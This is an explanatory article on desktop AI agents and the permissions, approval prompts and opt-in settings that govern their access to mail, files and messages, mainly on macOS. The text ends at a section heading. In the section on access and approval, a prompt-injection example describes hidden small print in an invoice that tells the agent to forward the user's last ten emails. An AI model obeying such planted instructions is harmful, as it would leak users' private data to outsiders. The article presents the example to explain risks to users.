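# Desktop AI agents in mail, files and notes: opt-in access, approval prompts and early security incidents

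## What is a desktop agent, and what can it do in mail, files and notes?

A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's computer using the files and programs there. If a user asks it to sort a downloads folder or answer an email, it moves the files or sends the reply itself, whereas a chatbot would only write text for the user to act on. Much of its work takes place in native applications, which are programs on the computer rather than websites, such as Mail, Notes or Messages on a Mac.

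Microsoft announced an agent of this kind for Windows in October 2025, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta followed in 2026. An agent is of little use without access to private material. The makers give users much the same two assurances, that this access stays off until the user turns it on and that the agent asks before it does anything serious. How far users can rely on these assurances depends partly on how the agent works internally.

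### The working cycle

At the centre of a desktop agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. As Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam explain in *From model to agent* (2026), an engineering post from OpenAI, a model that uses a tool "actually only proposes a tool call", and other software has to execute it. The work proceeds in a loop:

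1. The agent software assembles the model's context, meaning all the text that the model receives: the user's request, the conversation so far and instructions for the available tools.
2. The model responds with a proposed action, such as a command that searches a folder for a file name.
3. The software carries out the action and captures the result.
4. The software adds the result to the context and passes it back to the model, which either proposes another action or writes a final answer.

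Xu and colleagues describe this loop as it runs in a container, an enclosed environment on OpenAI's servers. A desktop agent follows the same loop, but the third step can take place among the user's own files and programs.

An agent may act by running a command that moves or edits files. It may also use a connector, a component that gives it access to one application or service. For example, the Apple Messages plugin for ChatGPT lets it search a user's messages, draft replies and send them, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). Some agents operate programs through the screen. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an agent that can "click, type and scroll like a human would", and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of ChatGPT finding the over-budget categories in a Numbers spreadsheet.

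Users can extend an agent with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. In OpenAI's version, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and any supporting material. The model reads the instructions and runs the skill's scripts through the same loop it uses for other tasks, so whoever wrote the skill can influence what the agent does.

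Everything the agent reads is added to the context, so an email the software fetches during a task sits in the same body of text as the user's request. The context has a size limit, which long tasks can reach. Xu and colleagues describe how the software can save space by cutting long results to a set length, keeping the beginning and end, and by compacting the earlier conversation into a shorter representation. OpenAI designed compaction to preserve important details, but the model can no longer use any that are lost, which in principle could include an instruction the user gave at the start.

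### The model and the software that holds the permissions

In a desktop agent, the operating system grants permissions to the agent software. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, distinguishes the model, which generates responses or decides which tool to use, from the agent software, which determines which tools are available and what those tools can access. If a user gives an agent access to mail and later switches to a different model, the access remains.

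Some products separate the agent from the model. OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent, runs on the user's own machine, and the user supplies the model, as Suganthan notes in *Manus is renting cloud computers to its own AI agent*. Computer, a program from the Open WebUI software project, ships without a model and accepts any that the user connects.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, adds a further division between proposing an action and approving it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can suggest an action, but a separate component, Sentinel, determines whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user for approval. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. If the design works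 as Meta describes it, a mistaken proposal from the model has to get past a second component before it has any effect outside the machine. However, Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, and separating it from Muse does not guarantee that its decisions are right.

What a model can affect depends on its tools, even when it runs locally, on the user's computer instead of a company's servers. Running locally can improve privacy. MacStories points out that data stays on the Mac with Perplexity's Local Computer, which starts tasks on a local model. But a local model can still have tools that change files and run commands. In LM Studio Bionic, another program for local models, Shivam found that an agent with coding capabilities switched on can do both within a folder that the user selects. Open WebUI's Computer, which also works with local models, gives much wider access. Open WebUI warns that anyone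 who signs in gets full access to the host machine's files and command line.

A local model with a mail connector can send email as readily as a cloud model can. Perplexity's Local Computer restricts its model with a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, but cloud models remain available with the user's permission for tasks such as browsing the web. Meta, which offers a model for local agents called Muse Glimmer, says that an agent that manages a schedule, drafts replies and organises files "needs deep access to your context".

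Conversely, an agent that runs in the cloud may also work on the user's own computer. Meta's Muse runs in the company's data centres on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which is reserved for one user. Its Mac app can work with files, messages, calendar, notes and mail in their native applications, according to a TechCrunch report that Tsai quotes in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (2026). ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for longer tasks, runs in the cloud when used on the web or a phone, but in the desktop app it can also use local files and applications with the user's permission, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026).

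### An example: the supplier's invoice

Suppose a supplier has emailed an invoice. The user asks the agent to find it, compare the amount with a budget spreadsheet, save a note of the result and reply to the supplier. Shivam uses a similar task to illustrate why an agent may need files, applications, a browser and communication tools for a single request.

| Step | What the agent reads | What the agent changes |
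|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice in the mail | Search results, then the text and attachments of the messages it opens | Nothing of substance, though the mail program may mark messages as read |
| Compare it with the spreadsheet | The relevant rows, or the whole file | Nothing |
| Save a note | The result of the comparison, and the existing note if it adds to one | A new or longer note, which the user can correct or delete |
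| Send a reply | The supplier's message and address | A message in the supplier's inbox, which the user cannot count on taking back |

The first two steps need only read access. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's dots, personal agents that run continuously, have no assigned task, they do background research through read-only connections, so they cannot send messages or take action on their own. Even with read-only access, an agent looking for one invoice may open unrelated messages, and their text goes into the context. If the model runs on a company's servers, that text is sent there too.

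Unlike the other steps, the reply affects another person. It can also include anything in the agent's context, such as a budget figure from the spreadsheet that the user never meant the supplier to see. An early mistake also affects every step that depends on it. If the agent picks last month's invoice at the start, the comparison, the note and the reply will all be wrong, though none will look wrong by itself.

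Products already on the market can access what each part of this task requires. Google's examples for Gemini Spark, its agent for the Mac, include putting figures from a folder of invoices into a spreadsheet, AppleInsider reports. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that let ChatGPT read mail, manage drafts and send email, according to MacRumors. A dot can notice an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval. Muse can draw on emails, messages and notes for an end-of-day summary, according to Digital Trends' *Meta's new AI agent can now get things done across your Mac*. Most of these examples come from the products' makers. They are good evidence of what the products can access, but much weaker evidence of how often the products get such a task right.

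### Access, permission and approval

Opt-in access stays off until the user turns it on. Copilot Actions, Microsoft's agent for Windows, is off by default, and the user enables it with a setting. Muse's access to a Mac is also opt-in, according to Business Today's *From files to emails*.

A standing permission lasts until the user withdraws it. With an approval prompt, the agent asks the user before it takes a particular action. ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin offers both. iClarified (2026) reports that, by default, ChatGPT sends a message only after the user has approved its text and recipients. The user can choose "Allow once" for that message or "Always allow sending to this chat", which creates a standing permission for the conversation. OpenAI warns that the "Always allow" option removes the final review before a message goes out.

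Approval prompts mostly concern sensitive actions, meaning actions that are hard to undo or that affect others, such as sending, deleting, sharing or paying. Some makers promise these prompts more firmly than others. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch post for an agent built on the company's Claude models, says the agent will ask before "any significant actions" but does not list them. Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions or important decisions. In the invoice task, sending the reply is plainly a sensitive action. Saving the note is probably not, unless it overwrites something the user needs.

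In indirect prompt injection, an agent reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection and says the instructions can hide in documents and on-screen elements. It lists exfiltration, the sending of a user's data to someone who should not have it, as one possible result. The supplier's invoice, for example, could contain a line of small print with an instruction to forward the last ten emails to some address. That line would enter the context in the first step, beside the user's request, and the model would have to recognise that only the request came from the user. Anthropic says it has built sophisticated defences against prompt injection, but describes the security of agents' real-world actions as "still an active area of development".

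### The main products

The products in the table differ in how closely they fit the definition of a desktop agent. Copilot Actions and Claude Cowork work directly on local files. The Apple Messages plugin is a connector that lets ChatGPT act in one more application. Muse and dots each run on their own cloud computer. Muse reaches the user's machine through its Mac app, while dots connect to more than 4,000 applications through OpenAI's plugins. The dates for Cowork and dots come from launch-day reports, Willison (2026), *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, and Bonifacic (2026), *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

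| Date | Product and maker | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Copilot Actions (Microsoft) | Operates Windows applications and works on local files under an account separate from the user's | Microsoft |
| 12 January 2026 | Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Reads, edits and creates files in folders that the user chooses | Anthropic; Willison |
| By July 2026 | OpenClaw (open source) | Runs on the user's own machine with a model of the user's choice | Suganthan; AppleInsider |
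| By July 2026 | Personal Computer (Perplexity) | Joins Perplexity's agent platform to the local applications of a Mac mini | AppleInsider |
| 1 July 2026 | Gemini Spark for macOS (Google) | Sorts and moves local files and uses their contents in Google's online programs | AppleInsider |
| 20 August 2026 | Apple Messages plugin for ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Searches conversations, drafts replies and sends them | MacRumors |
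| September 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Runs in the cloud and, through a Mac app, acts in files, Messages, Calendar, Notes and Mail | Meta; Tsai |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Run continuously in the cloud and act in the applications that the user connects | Digital Trends; Bonifacic |

Several of these dates refer to limited releases. Microsoft announced Copilot Actions as an experimental feature for testers of early Windows versions. Anthropic first offered Cowork only on the Mac, to subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month, and brought it to Windows on 10 February 2026. Google released Gemini Spark for macOS as a beta for adult subscribers to its most expensive plan, starting in the United States.

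## How does an agent get into other applications on a computer?

An agent looking for the supplier's invoice can get into the user's mail in several ways. The agent software can open the files where the Mail program stores messages, send Mail a scripted command, or operate Mail's window as a person would. It can also take a picture of the screen for the model to read, or use a connector, which may bypass the Mail program.

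These routes differ in what they expose and what the user has to allow. The table lists the permissions for macOS up to version 27.2.

| Route | What the agent can read | What it can change | Permission | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening files directly | Documents, and the stored data of programs such as Mail and Messages | Files | Files & Folders for ordinary folders, Full Disk Access for other programs' data | A dialog for a folder; a switch in System Settings for Full Disk Access |
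| Scripted commands | Whatever the other application offers to scripts | The same, which can include sending | Automation | A request the first time the agent tries to control the application |
| Operating windows | Text and controls in the windows | Most things the user could do by hand | Accessibility, which became part of Device Control and Data Access in macOS 27 | An alert, then a switch in System Settings |
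| Reading the screen | Whatever is visible | Nothing by itself | Screen & System Audio Recording | A switch in System Settings |
| Connector | What the connector offers | What the connector offers | Depends on where the data is | A sign-in page or the agent's own settings |

### Opening files and databases directly

Mail, Messages and Safari keep their data in files on disk. A program that can read those files can search years of correspondence without opening the applications. This route is better for reading than for acting, because adding a row to the Messages database does not send a message. An agent that has to reply also needs another route.

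Apple restricted direct reading in stages. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) reported that applications would need the user's express consent to reach the mail database, message history and Safari data. Since macOS 10.15, they have also needed consent for files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop and iCloud Drive, and on network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*.

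The system that enforces this has the name Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), an article on Howard Oakley's website about Macs, traces what happens in macOS 26.4 when an application tries to list a folder or open a file for reading:

1. macOS passes the request to its sandbox service.
2. The sandbox service asks TCC whether this application has authorisation for this location.
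3. TCC consults its database of earlier decisions and checks the application's signature and other properties.
4. TCC tells the sandbox service to approve or deny the request.

If the user has not yet decided whether to allow access, a dialog can appear, which for the Desktop folder offers "Allow" and "Don't Allow", according to Apple's *Allow apps to access your desktop information*. The application then appears under Files & Folders in the Privacy & Security settings, where the user can change the decision for each location.

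The "Files & Folders" check applies to reading. The Eclectic Light Company found that an application can write a file into one of the folders it covers without this check, as long as the user's account has ordinary permission to write there. An agent that cannot read the Documents folder may therefore still be able to save files in it.

TCC also treats some user actions as permission. If the user picks a file in the Open dialog, drags it onto an application or double-clicks it, macOS allows access to that file without a separate prompt.

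Some agents work by running command tools, which have no window for a consent request. macOS therefore looks for the application responsible for the tool. For most tools that a user runs from Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, that application is Terminal itself. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) notes that many people prefer to give Terminal Full Disk Access for this reason. Every tool they run from Terminal then has the same access, including any agent they start there, even if they turned the setting on years ago for an unrelated job.

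### Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access lets an application read all files on the Mac. Apple's *App privacy access settings* lists among these the data of Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, Time Machine backups, and some administrative settings for all users. But Full Disk Access cannot override the ordinary file permissions that control which user accounts may open a file (The Eclectic Light Company, *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, 2025).

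Full Disk Access is so broad because a backup program has to copy everything. A backup without the user's mail would be of little use after a disk failure, and a program that had to ask about every protected folder could hardly run overnight. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces a post of 2 October 2026 in which Apple says that Full Disk Access "largely sidesteps" its privacy controls so that backup applications can work. Heer objects that this description is too narrow, since he has also given the permission to disk utilities, Terminal and the drawing program Sketch.

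Desktop agents are now among the programs that use Full Disk Access. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the desktop programs for OpenClaw, dots and Muse often encourage users to turn it on so the agents can do more kinds of tasks. Some people run agents on a separate machine to avoid putting their own data at risk.

Neither an application nor its installer can grant the application full disk access on macOS. The user has to turn it on in System Settings. The backup company Axcient tells customers in *How to enable full disk access for agent service on macOS* that they must do this by hand and that backups will fail until they do. If an employer manages the Mac, however, the employer can use management software to specify which applications have access.

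Apple has also had to protect the user's TCC database, which records these decisions. A post that Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* says that macOS 27 (Golden Gate) moved the database to a new location, so attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer use that access to change the user's privacy settings. A commenter adds that the database is still writable if the user has turned off System Integrity Protection, the feature that guards system files.

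An application without Full Disk Access gets an error when it tries to read a protected file. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* reports that macOS records the attempt, and that the application can then appear in the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. Its developer can direct the user to that screen and ask them to turn the switch on. The user still decides, but one click exposes everything the setting protects.

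An application has no reliable way to check whether it has Full Disk Access on macOS. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a backup program asks how to check for the permission. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, answers that there is no general method. He suggests trying to read a few important locations, but warns that other security software can make a read fail even when the permission is on. Agent software has the same problem, so a message that the agent "cannot access Mail" may be only a guess about the cause.

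In macOS 15, an application triggered a prompt when it tried to enter another developer's container, a folder reserved for one application's data. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that the new version refuses such requests without a dialog. The user can still allow the access, but only in the settings.

### Sending scripted commands

On a Mac, one application can control another by sending it commands called Apple events, usually written in Apple's scripting language, AppleScript. UNC Asheville's *Understanding privacy controls* gives the example of a text editor that controls Finder, the Mac's file manager, to manage files and folders. The target application's developers decide which commands scripts can use. Mail, for instance, lets scripts find, read, write and send messages.

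This route needs the Automation permission. macOS prompts the user the first time one application tries to control another, and the permission covers only that pair, so an agent may be allowed to control Mail but not Finder. Once the user agrees, the agent can send later commands to the same application without another prompt.

Apple says it requires permission for automation and accessibility so that apps can't use them to get around other protections. Without this requirement, an agent that cannot open Mail's files could get their text by having Mail read them.

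### Operating windows through the accessibility interface

Apple built the accessibility interface for people who cannot easily use a screen, mouse or keyboard. Applications use it to describe the parts of their windows to other software, such as a button and its label or a text field and its contents. A screen reader reads these descriptions aloud. An agent can pass them to the model and then press the button or fill in the field.

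An agent with accessibility permission can work in most programs with ordinary windows, whereas scripts work only in applications that support them. The agent could open Messages, select a conversation, read it and type a reply, even without access to the Messages database. The user first receives an alert and then has to turn on the permission in System Settings, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*.

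Apple renamed this permission and changed how it is presented during 2026. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, a thread among people who administer Macs for organisations, dmccluskey (2026) noticed new pop-ups for "Device Control and Data Access" in August. After the general release, another administrator reported that the Accessibility setting was gone and that the new one had to be used instead.

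The new name describes the scope better. Apple says that an application with this access can read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other application, according to a report quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). Up to macOS 27.2, one switch covered all of this, so a user who turned it on to let an agent fill in forms also agreed to the rest. Apple divided the switch in 27.3.

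macOS 27.0 also removed employers' ability to grant this permission through a management profile, as an Apple engineer confirms in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. Employees instead see a prompt with "Allow" already selected, which they may decline, as a developer explains in *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*.

### Reading the screen

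The accessibility interface describes some programs' windows poorly or not at all. In those cases, an agent can take a screenshot, and the model works out from the image where the text and buttons are. Taking the screenshot requires the Screen & System Audio Recording permission, which Apple says lets an application record the screen and audio, or only the audio.

A screenshot contains whatever is on the screen. If a notification shows a private message while the agent is comparing an invoice with a budget, the message can end up in the screenshot and so in the model's context. To click on or change anything, the agent also needs permission to control the computer.

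Remote-support programs, which let a technician see and operate someone else's Mac, need much the same permissions as desktop agents. N-able's *macOS security settings* tells users of its Take Control program to turn on Full Disk Access, Accessibility, Remote Desktop and Screen & System Audio Recording. An administrator has to do this at the machine. An agent with similar permissions can access about as much as a remote technician can, and it may work while nobody is watching the screen.

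### Using a connector

A connector to an online service usually works through the user's account. The user signs in, the service issues the agent a credential, and the agent requests data from the service's servers. An agent that reads mail this way doesn't use the Mail program or its files, so it can read the same messages from the server even if the user refuses every macOS permission request.

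A connector to data stored on the Mac depends on the other routes. According to Heer, Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a Messages Connector in Meta's own software to read Messages. macOS enforces only the first requirement. If the user grants Full Disk Access but leaves the connector off, macOS still allows Muse to open the Messages database, and only Meta's software stops it. Whether that safeguard worked correctly for one user is disputed.

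### The ordinary Windows model

A classic Windows desktop program starts with much more access than a Mac application does. Windows runs it under the account of the person who opened it and checks whether that account is allowed to use each file requested, usually regardless of which program made the request. A program installed to rename photographs can therefore generally open the user's documents, stored mail and browser data without a prompt.

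An agent's access has limits. Changes to protected parts of the system need an administrator's approval, some newer applications run in a restricted environment, and a password manager encrypts its files so that other programs cannot read their contents. But for most of a person's own data, the boundary is between user accounts. Alpert (2025) observes in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that this boundary does little in practice because people do all their work under a single account.

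For an agent built as a classic Windows program, the setting that turns on access to a folder may exist only in the agent's own software. If that software has a fault or ignores the setting, Windows will not normally stop it from opening the folder. Microsoft's own agent, Copilot Actions, instead runs under a separate account.

### Everything except the password manager and the bank

Alpert's main complaint applies to both Macs and Windows machines. She argues that desktop operating systems were never meant to strongly separate the programs on one machine, and that users must turn off most of the protections that do exist to let an agent act. She would like to give an agent access to everything on her computer except her password manager, her bank and a few files and settings that contain access keys, but she finds no good way to specify this.

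The macOS permissions up to 27.2 support her point, since Full Disk Access has no list of exceptions. A user can instead allow only certain folders and control of Mail, which works well for a narrow job like the invoice. It works less well for a general assistant, whose appeal is that the user does not have to foresee what it will need. The bank is harder still to exclude because it is a website inside a browser, and permission to control Safari covers both the news pages the user reads and the bank page where they are logged in.

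macOS 27 has a new protection for the data folders of selected applications, according to a post that Tsai quotes. The post's author found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, while the folder of MacPass, a password manager, was "wide open". Apple maintains the list of protected applications, so users do not get the choice that Alpert wants. One commenter complained that the protection also kept him out of Firefox files that people are supposed to be able to edit.

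### Access that the settings do not show

Even a user who has chosen permissions carefully may not be able to see everything an application can access. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, Tsai discusses Oakley's finding that when a user opens something from a protected folder through the Open dialog, macOS can lift the restriction on the whole folder for that application. The Privacy & Security settings do not record the change, so an application can have unrestricted access to Documents even though the settings list it as blocked or do not list it at all.

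Tsai had assumed that such access ended when the application quit. According to Oakley, it lasts until the user runs a reset command in Terminal and restarts the Mac. One reader replied that this did not work for him, and that he had to start the Mac from another disk and delete a hidden attribute from the folder. Tsai more often has the opposite problem, where macOS prompts him again for access he has already given.

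Oakley demonstrated the effect with a small test application that anyone can download to check the finding. The finding concerns folders such as Documents and does not show that an application can get into the Messages database in the same way. If a user attaches a single document to a desktop agent through the Open dialog, the agent may also be able to read the other files in that folder.

In *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple*, Tsai quotes a user who could still find emails with a search program after withdrawing its Full Disk Access. The user reported this to Apple in September 2023. Apple later closed the case, saying it could not identify a security issue.

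### What a program can reach and what an agent may do

Even complete and accurate settings would determine only which files and applications a program can reach, not what an agent may do there or for what purpose.

A backup program with permission to read a user's mail reads every message, but it follows code that its developers wrote in advance, and the user knows roughly what will happen to the copies. An agent with the same permission acts on proposals from a model, which depend partly on text the agent has just read, so the user cannot tell from the permission what the agent will do next.

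The macOS Automation permission can allow more than the user's task requires. Permission to control Mail, for example, lets an agent search for one invoice, but also reply to the supplier or message everyone in the address book. macOS passes on commands from an application that has permission. It has no record of the task the user set, so it cannot check whether a command fits that task. The permission also stays the same when the user adds a skill to the agent.

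These permissions also do not control what happens to data after the agent has read it. Apple tells users that any information a third-party application collects from the Desktop folder is subject to its developer's terms and privacy policy.

It is still useful to limit what an agent can reach, because an agent that cannot open Messages cannot leak what is in it, no matter what mistakes the model makes. But a user who wants an agent to read mail freely and ask before sending any cannot set that rule through macOS permissions in versions up to 27.2, so the agent's maker has to provide it.

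## What does a user agree to when switching the access on?

To switch on an agent's access, a user usually makes several choices, some in the agent's own software and some in the operating system. A user who makes them one at a time may not notice how much access they have granted in total. One example is ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin, whose set-up several outlets described when OpenAI released it in August 2026.

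### Setting up the Apple Messages plugin, screen by screen

1. The user installs the plugin from the Plugins list in the ChatGPT desktop app, where it appears under "Public", according to MacRumors.
2. ChatGPT shows a permissions screen of its own. Outlook Business reports that this screen tells the user the app will access the message history on the Mac.
3. The user turns on Full Disk Access for ChatGPT in System Settings.
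4. macOS asks whether ChatGPT may use the user's contacts. The choices are "Allow" and "Don't Allow", as in Apple's *Allow apps to use your contact information*.
5. The user lets ChatGPT send scripted commands to Messages.
6. The user gives ChatGPT the Accessibility permission, which lets it operate windows.

The user makes six decisions in all. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* groups the last two, AppleScript and Accessibility, as access to "automation tools", which would make five. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, lists them separately, and macOS has a separate permission for each.

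According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does not start reading messages at this point. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's New Apple Messages Feature On Mac Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) explains that the plugin does not work in ordinary chats, so the user has to open a session in ChatGPT Work or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user then has to ask for something that requires information from Messages, which is a seventh decision. By default, the user makes an eighth each time ChatGPT is about to send a message.

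Engadget concludes that nobody would install the plugin by accident, which seems right. But the user cannot choose among the system permissions, because ChatGPT needs all of them for the integration to work. Someone who only wants to search old conversations therefore also grants the permissions that make sending possible. After that, ChatGPT's own approval prompt is what separates reading from sending.

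The plugin "runs locally by default", according to Sataua's summary of OpenAI's account. ChatGPT does not build an index of the user's messages, and the desktop app keeps its conversations on the Mac. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, any messages it contains are stored there too and may contribute to ChatGPT's Memories, the details it retains about a user.

"Locally" describes where the app stores the conversation afterwards. OpenAI still processes the conversation while the user is working with ChatGPT, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out. If a user asks for a summary of a family group chat, the chat's text has to reach the model, even if OpenAI does not store it.

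Withdrawing the access also takes more than one step. A user who has chosen "Always allow" for a conversation can undo this by going to Settings > Computer use, selecting "Manage" next to Messages and removing the chat, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). This restores the approval prompt, but ChatGPT can still read the messages. To prevent that at system level, the user has to turn off Full Disk Access in the Mac's Privacy & Security settings. macOS gives this permission to the whole ChatGPT application, so removing only the plugin probably leaves the permission on.

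### Four meanings of "opt-in"

A company that calls its agent's access "opt-in" may mean that the user has to install the software, grant a system permission, enable a connector or start a task. How much each step protects the user depends on who enforces it and how long the user's choice lasts.

On a Mac, a newly installed application cannot yet read the user's mail or messages. Windows does not usually separate a classic program from the user's files, so installing the program may be the only choice that the system itself enforces.

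**Granting a system permission.** The operating system enforces this permission, which stands until the user withdraws it. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether an application could get around it. He added code to his own Mac program, which like Muse runs outside a sandbox, to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it because the program did not have Full Disk Access. When his program tried to control another application that might have the permission, such as Terminal, macOS showed a further prompt. Reece tried only two methods, but his results are good evidence that an agent's maker cannot simply bypass the permission.

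When a user enables a connector, the maker's own software enforces the choice. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* lists three levels of access for Muse's Messages connector: no access, read-only access, and read access after enabling Full Disk Access. It doesn't explain how the last two differ.

The same report quotes Meta executive David Singleton as saying that even a bug in the application could not bypass these protections. Reece's test supports this for a Mac with Full Disk Access off. Once it is on, the connector is the only remaining barrier, and a bug in Meta's software could bypass it.

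OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads Messages only when a request calls for it, so the user has a choice each time. This safeguard works less well for agents that act while the user is away. Claude Cowork can run scheduled tasks in the cloud while the user's computer is off. According to AppleInsider, Google says a user can start a Gemini Spark task from a phone and have it run on their Mac while they are away. Meta advertises that Muse can make suggestions unprompted. A single decision by the user may let agents like these use the data many times.

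The user may also not be the person who opts in. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, written for companies, says that "certain apps may be enabled by default" and that administrators can disable them. An employee may therefore find an app already available, though connecting a personal account to it can still be a separate step.

Muse users choose which applications to connect, but they have to opt out if they don't want Meta to train its AI models on their interactions. Meta says it does not share their conversations or the data on Muse's virtual machine with its advertising systems.

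### How narrowly can the user set the access?

Claude Cowork has the clearest limit on files. The user connects particular folders, and Claude can read and write only in those, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Anthropic says in *Desktop and filesystem access* that the agent can read, create and modify files "anywhere inside those folders".

How much protection this limit gives depends on the folder. One example Anthropic gives is having Claude organise the Downloads folder, where many people keep bank statements and medical letters. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends making a separate working folder and keeping backups. For the invoice task, the user could put the budget spreadsheet in its own folder and connect only that folder.

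The folder limit does not cover everything a user might add to Cowork. Some plugins include connectors that run on the user's computer, and Anthropic warns that these have the same permissions as any other program there. A user who connects one small folder and then installs such a plugin may have given access to much more than that folder.

In Cowork, the user can also set each tool in a connector, such as the one that sends email, to "Always allow", "Needs approval", "Always ask" or "Blocked". In Auto mode, which Anthropic is introducing as the default on most paid plans, Claude uses a tool marked "Needs approval" without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. A user who wants to be asked every time has to choose "Always ask", though Claude may still be able to get the same information through a different tool.

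Computer use, which lets Claude click and type in the user's applications, has a separate switch and is off until the user turns it on. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude asks before using each application. Some sensitive applications, including those for trading and cryptocurrency, are blocked by default, and the user can add others to a blocklist.

The blocklist partly provides the exceptions that Alpert wanted, but it blocks whole applications, so it does not block just a bank's website in a browser. Claude takes screenshots, so it can see private information in an application the user has allowed. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in a browser the user has not approved. Anthropic says it can stop Claude from seeing that browser window but cannot stop the link from opening.

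With Muse, users can let the agent read their mail without letting it send any. Axios reports that they can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A time limit could help someone who needs an agent for a single job and would forget to withdraw its access afterward. These limits are a feature of Meta's software, but the Mac's Full Disk Access permission has no expiry date.

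OpenAI offers similar levels for online accounts that a user connects to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user may be able to choose from "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". To stop future access, the user has to disconnect the account in ChatGPT, because choosing a stricter level leaves it connected. The service that holds the account may also let the user unlink it there.

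OpenClaw's set-up on Windows begins with three profiles, which Shivam describes:

- **Read-only** lets the agent see the screen and information about the device, but not run commands.
- **Standard** adds running commands, editing files, and converting between speech and text.
- **Full access** adds capabilities such as the camera, location and control of the browser.

The user can then adjust each capability, for example by always allowing location but having the agent ask before every screen capture. The profiles make a long list of settings manageable, but their names can mislead. Under "Read-only", the agent can still see any private message the user has open on the screen. For someone worried about their documents, "Standard" may be a bigger step than "Full access", because it is the first profile that lets the agent run commands and edit files.

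Much less is public about Google's Gemini Spark and Perplexity's Personal Computer. AppleInsider reports that Google says Spark will access only the files the user permits, but does not describe the screens where the user gives permission. Its only detail about setting up Personal Computer is that the user gives the product access to some stored files.

The table compares the products' settings. Anthropic's help pages have no publication date, but they describe a change that took effect on 6 October 2026.

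| Product | Off until the user | What set-up asks for | Narrowest limit | Where the data goes | How to withdraw access | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, files and connectors | Connects a folder or service | Folders; accounts for online services | One folder; one tool in a connector | Anthropic's servers for cloud tasks | Block the connector's tools; close the desktop app to cut off local files | Anthropic, undated; Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, undated |
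| Claude Cowork, computer use | Turns on a switch | Approval for each application | One application, plus a blocklist | Screenshots go to Claude | Turn off the switch or block the application | Anthropic, undated |
| ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin | Installs it and grants permissions | Full Disk Access, contacts, AppleScript, Accessibility | Sending: one conversation. Reading: no separate system limit for Messages | OpenAI processes it; storage is on the Mac by default | Turn off the macOS permissions; remove chats from the "Always allowed" list | MacRumors, 20 August 2026; iClarified, 20 August 2026; Sataua, 26 August 2026 |
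| Muse for Mac, Messages | Turns on the permission and the connector | Full Disk Access; Messages connector | Level of access in the connector | Meta's cloud, on a virtual machine for one user | Disconnect in Muse; turn off Full Disk Access | Meta, September 2026; NDTV Profit, 30 September 2026 |
| Gemini Spark for macOS | Permits access to files | Access to files | Files the user permits | Not specified; can use Google's online programs | Not specified | AppleInsider, 1 July 2026 |
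| Perplexity's Personal Computer | Not specified | Access to some stored files | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | AppleInsider, 1 July 2026 |
| OpenClaw on Windows | Chooses a profile during set-up | Read-only, Standard or Full access | One capability, with "Ask every time" for some | Depends on the model the user supplies | Turn off individual capabilities | Shivam, 5 October 2026 |

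### When the same permission comes to mean something else

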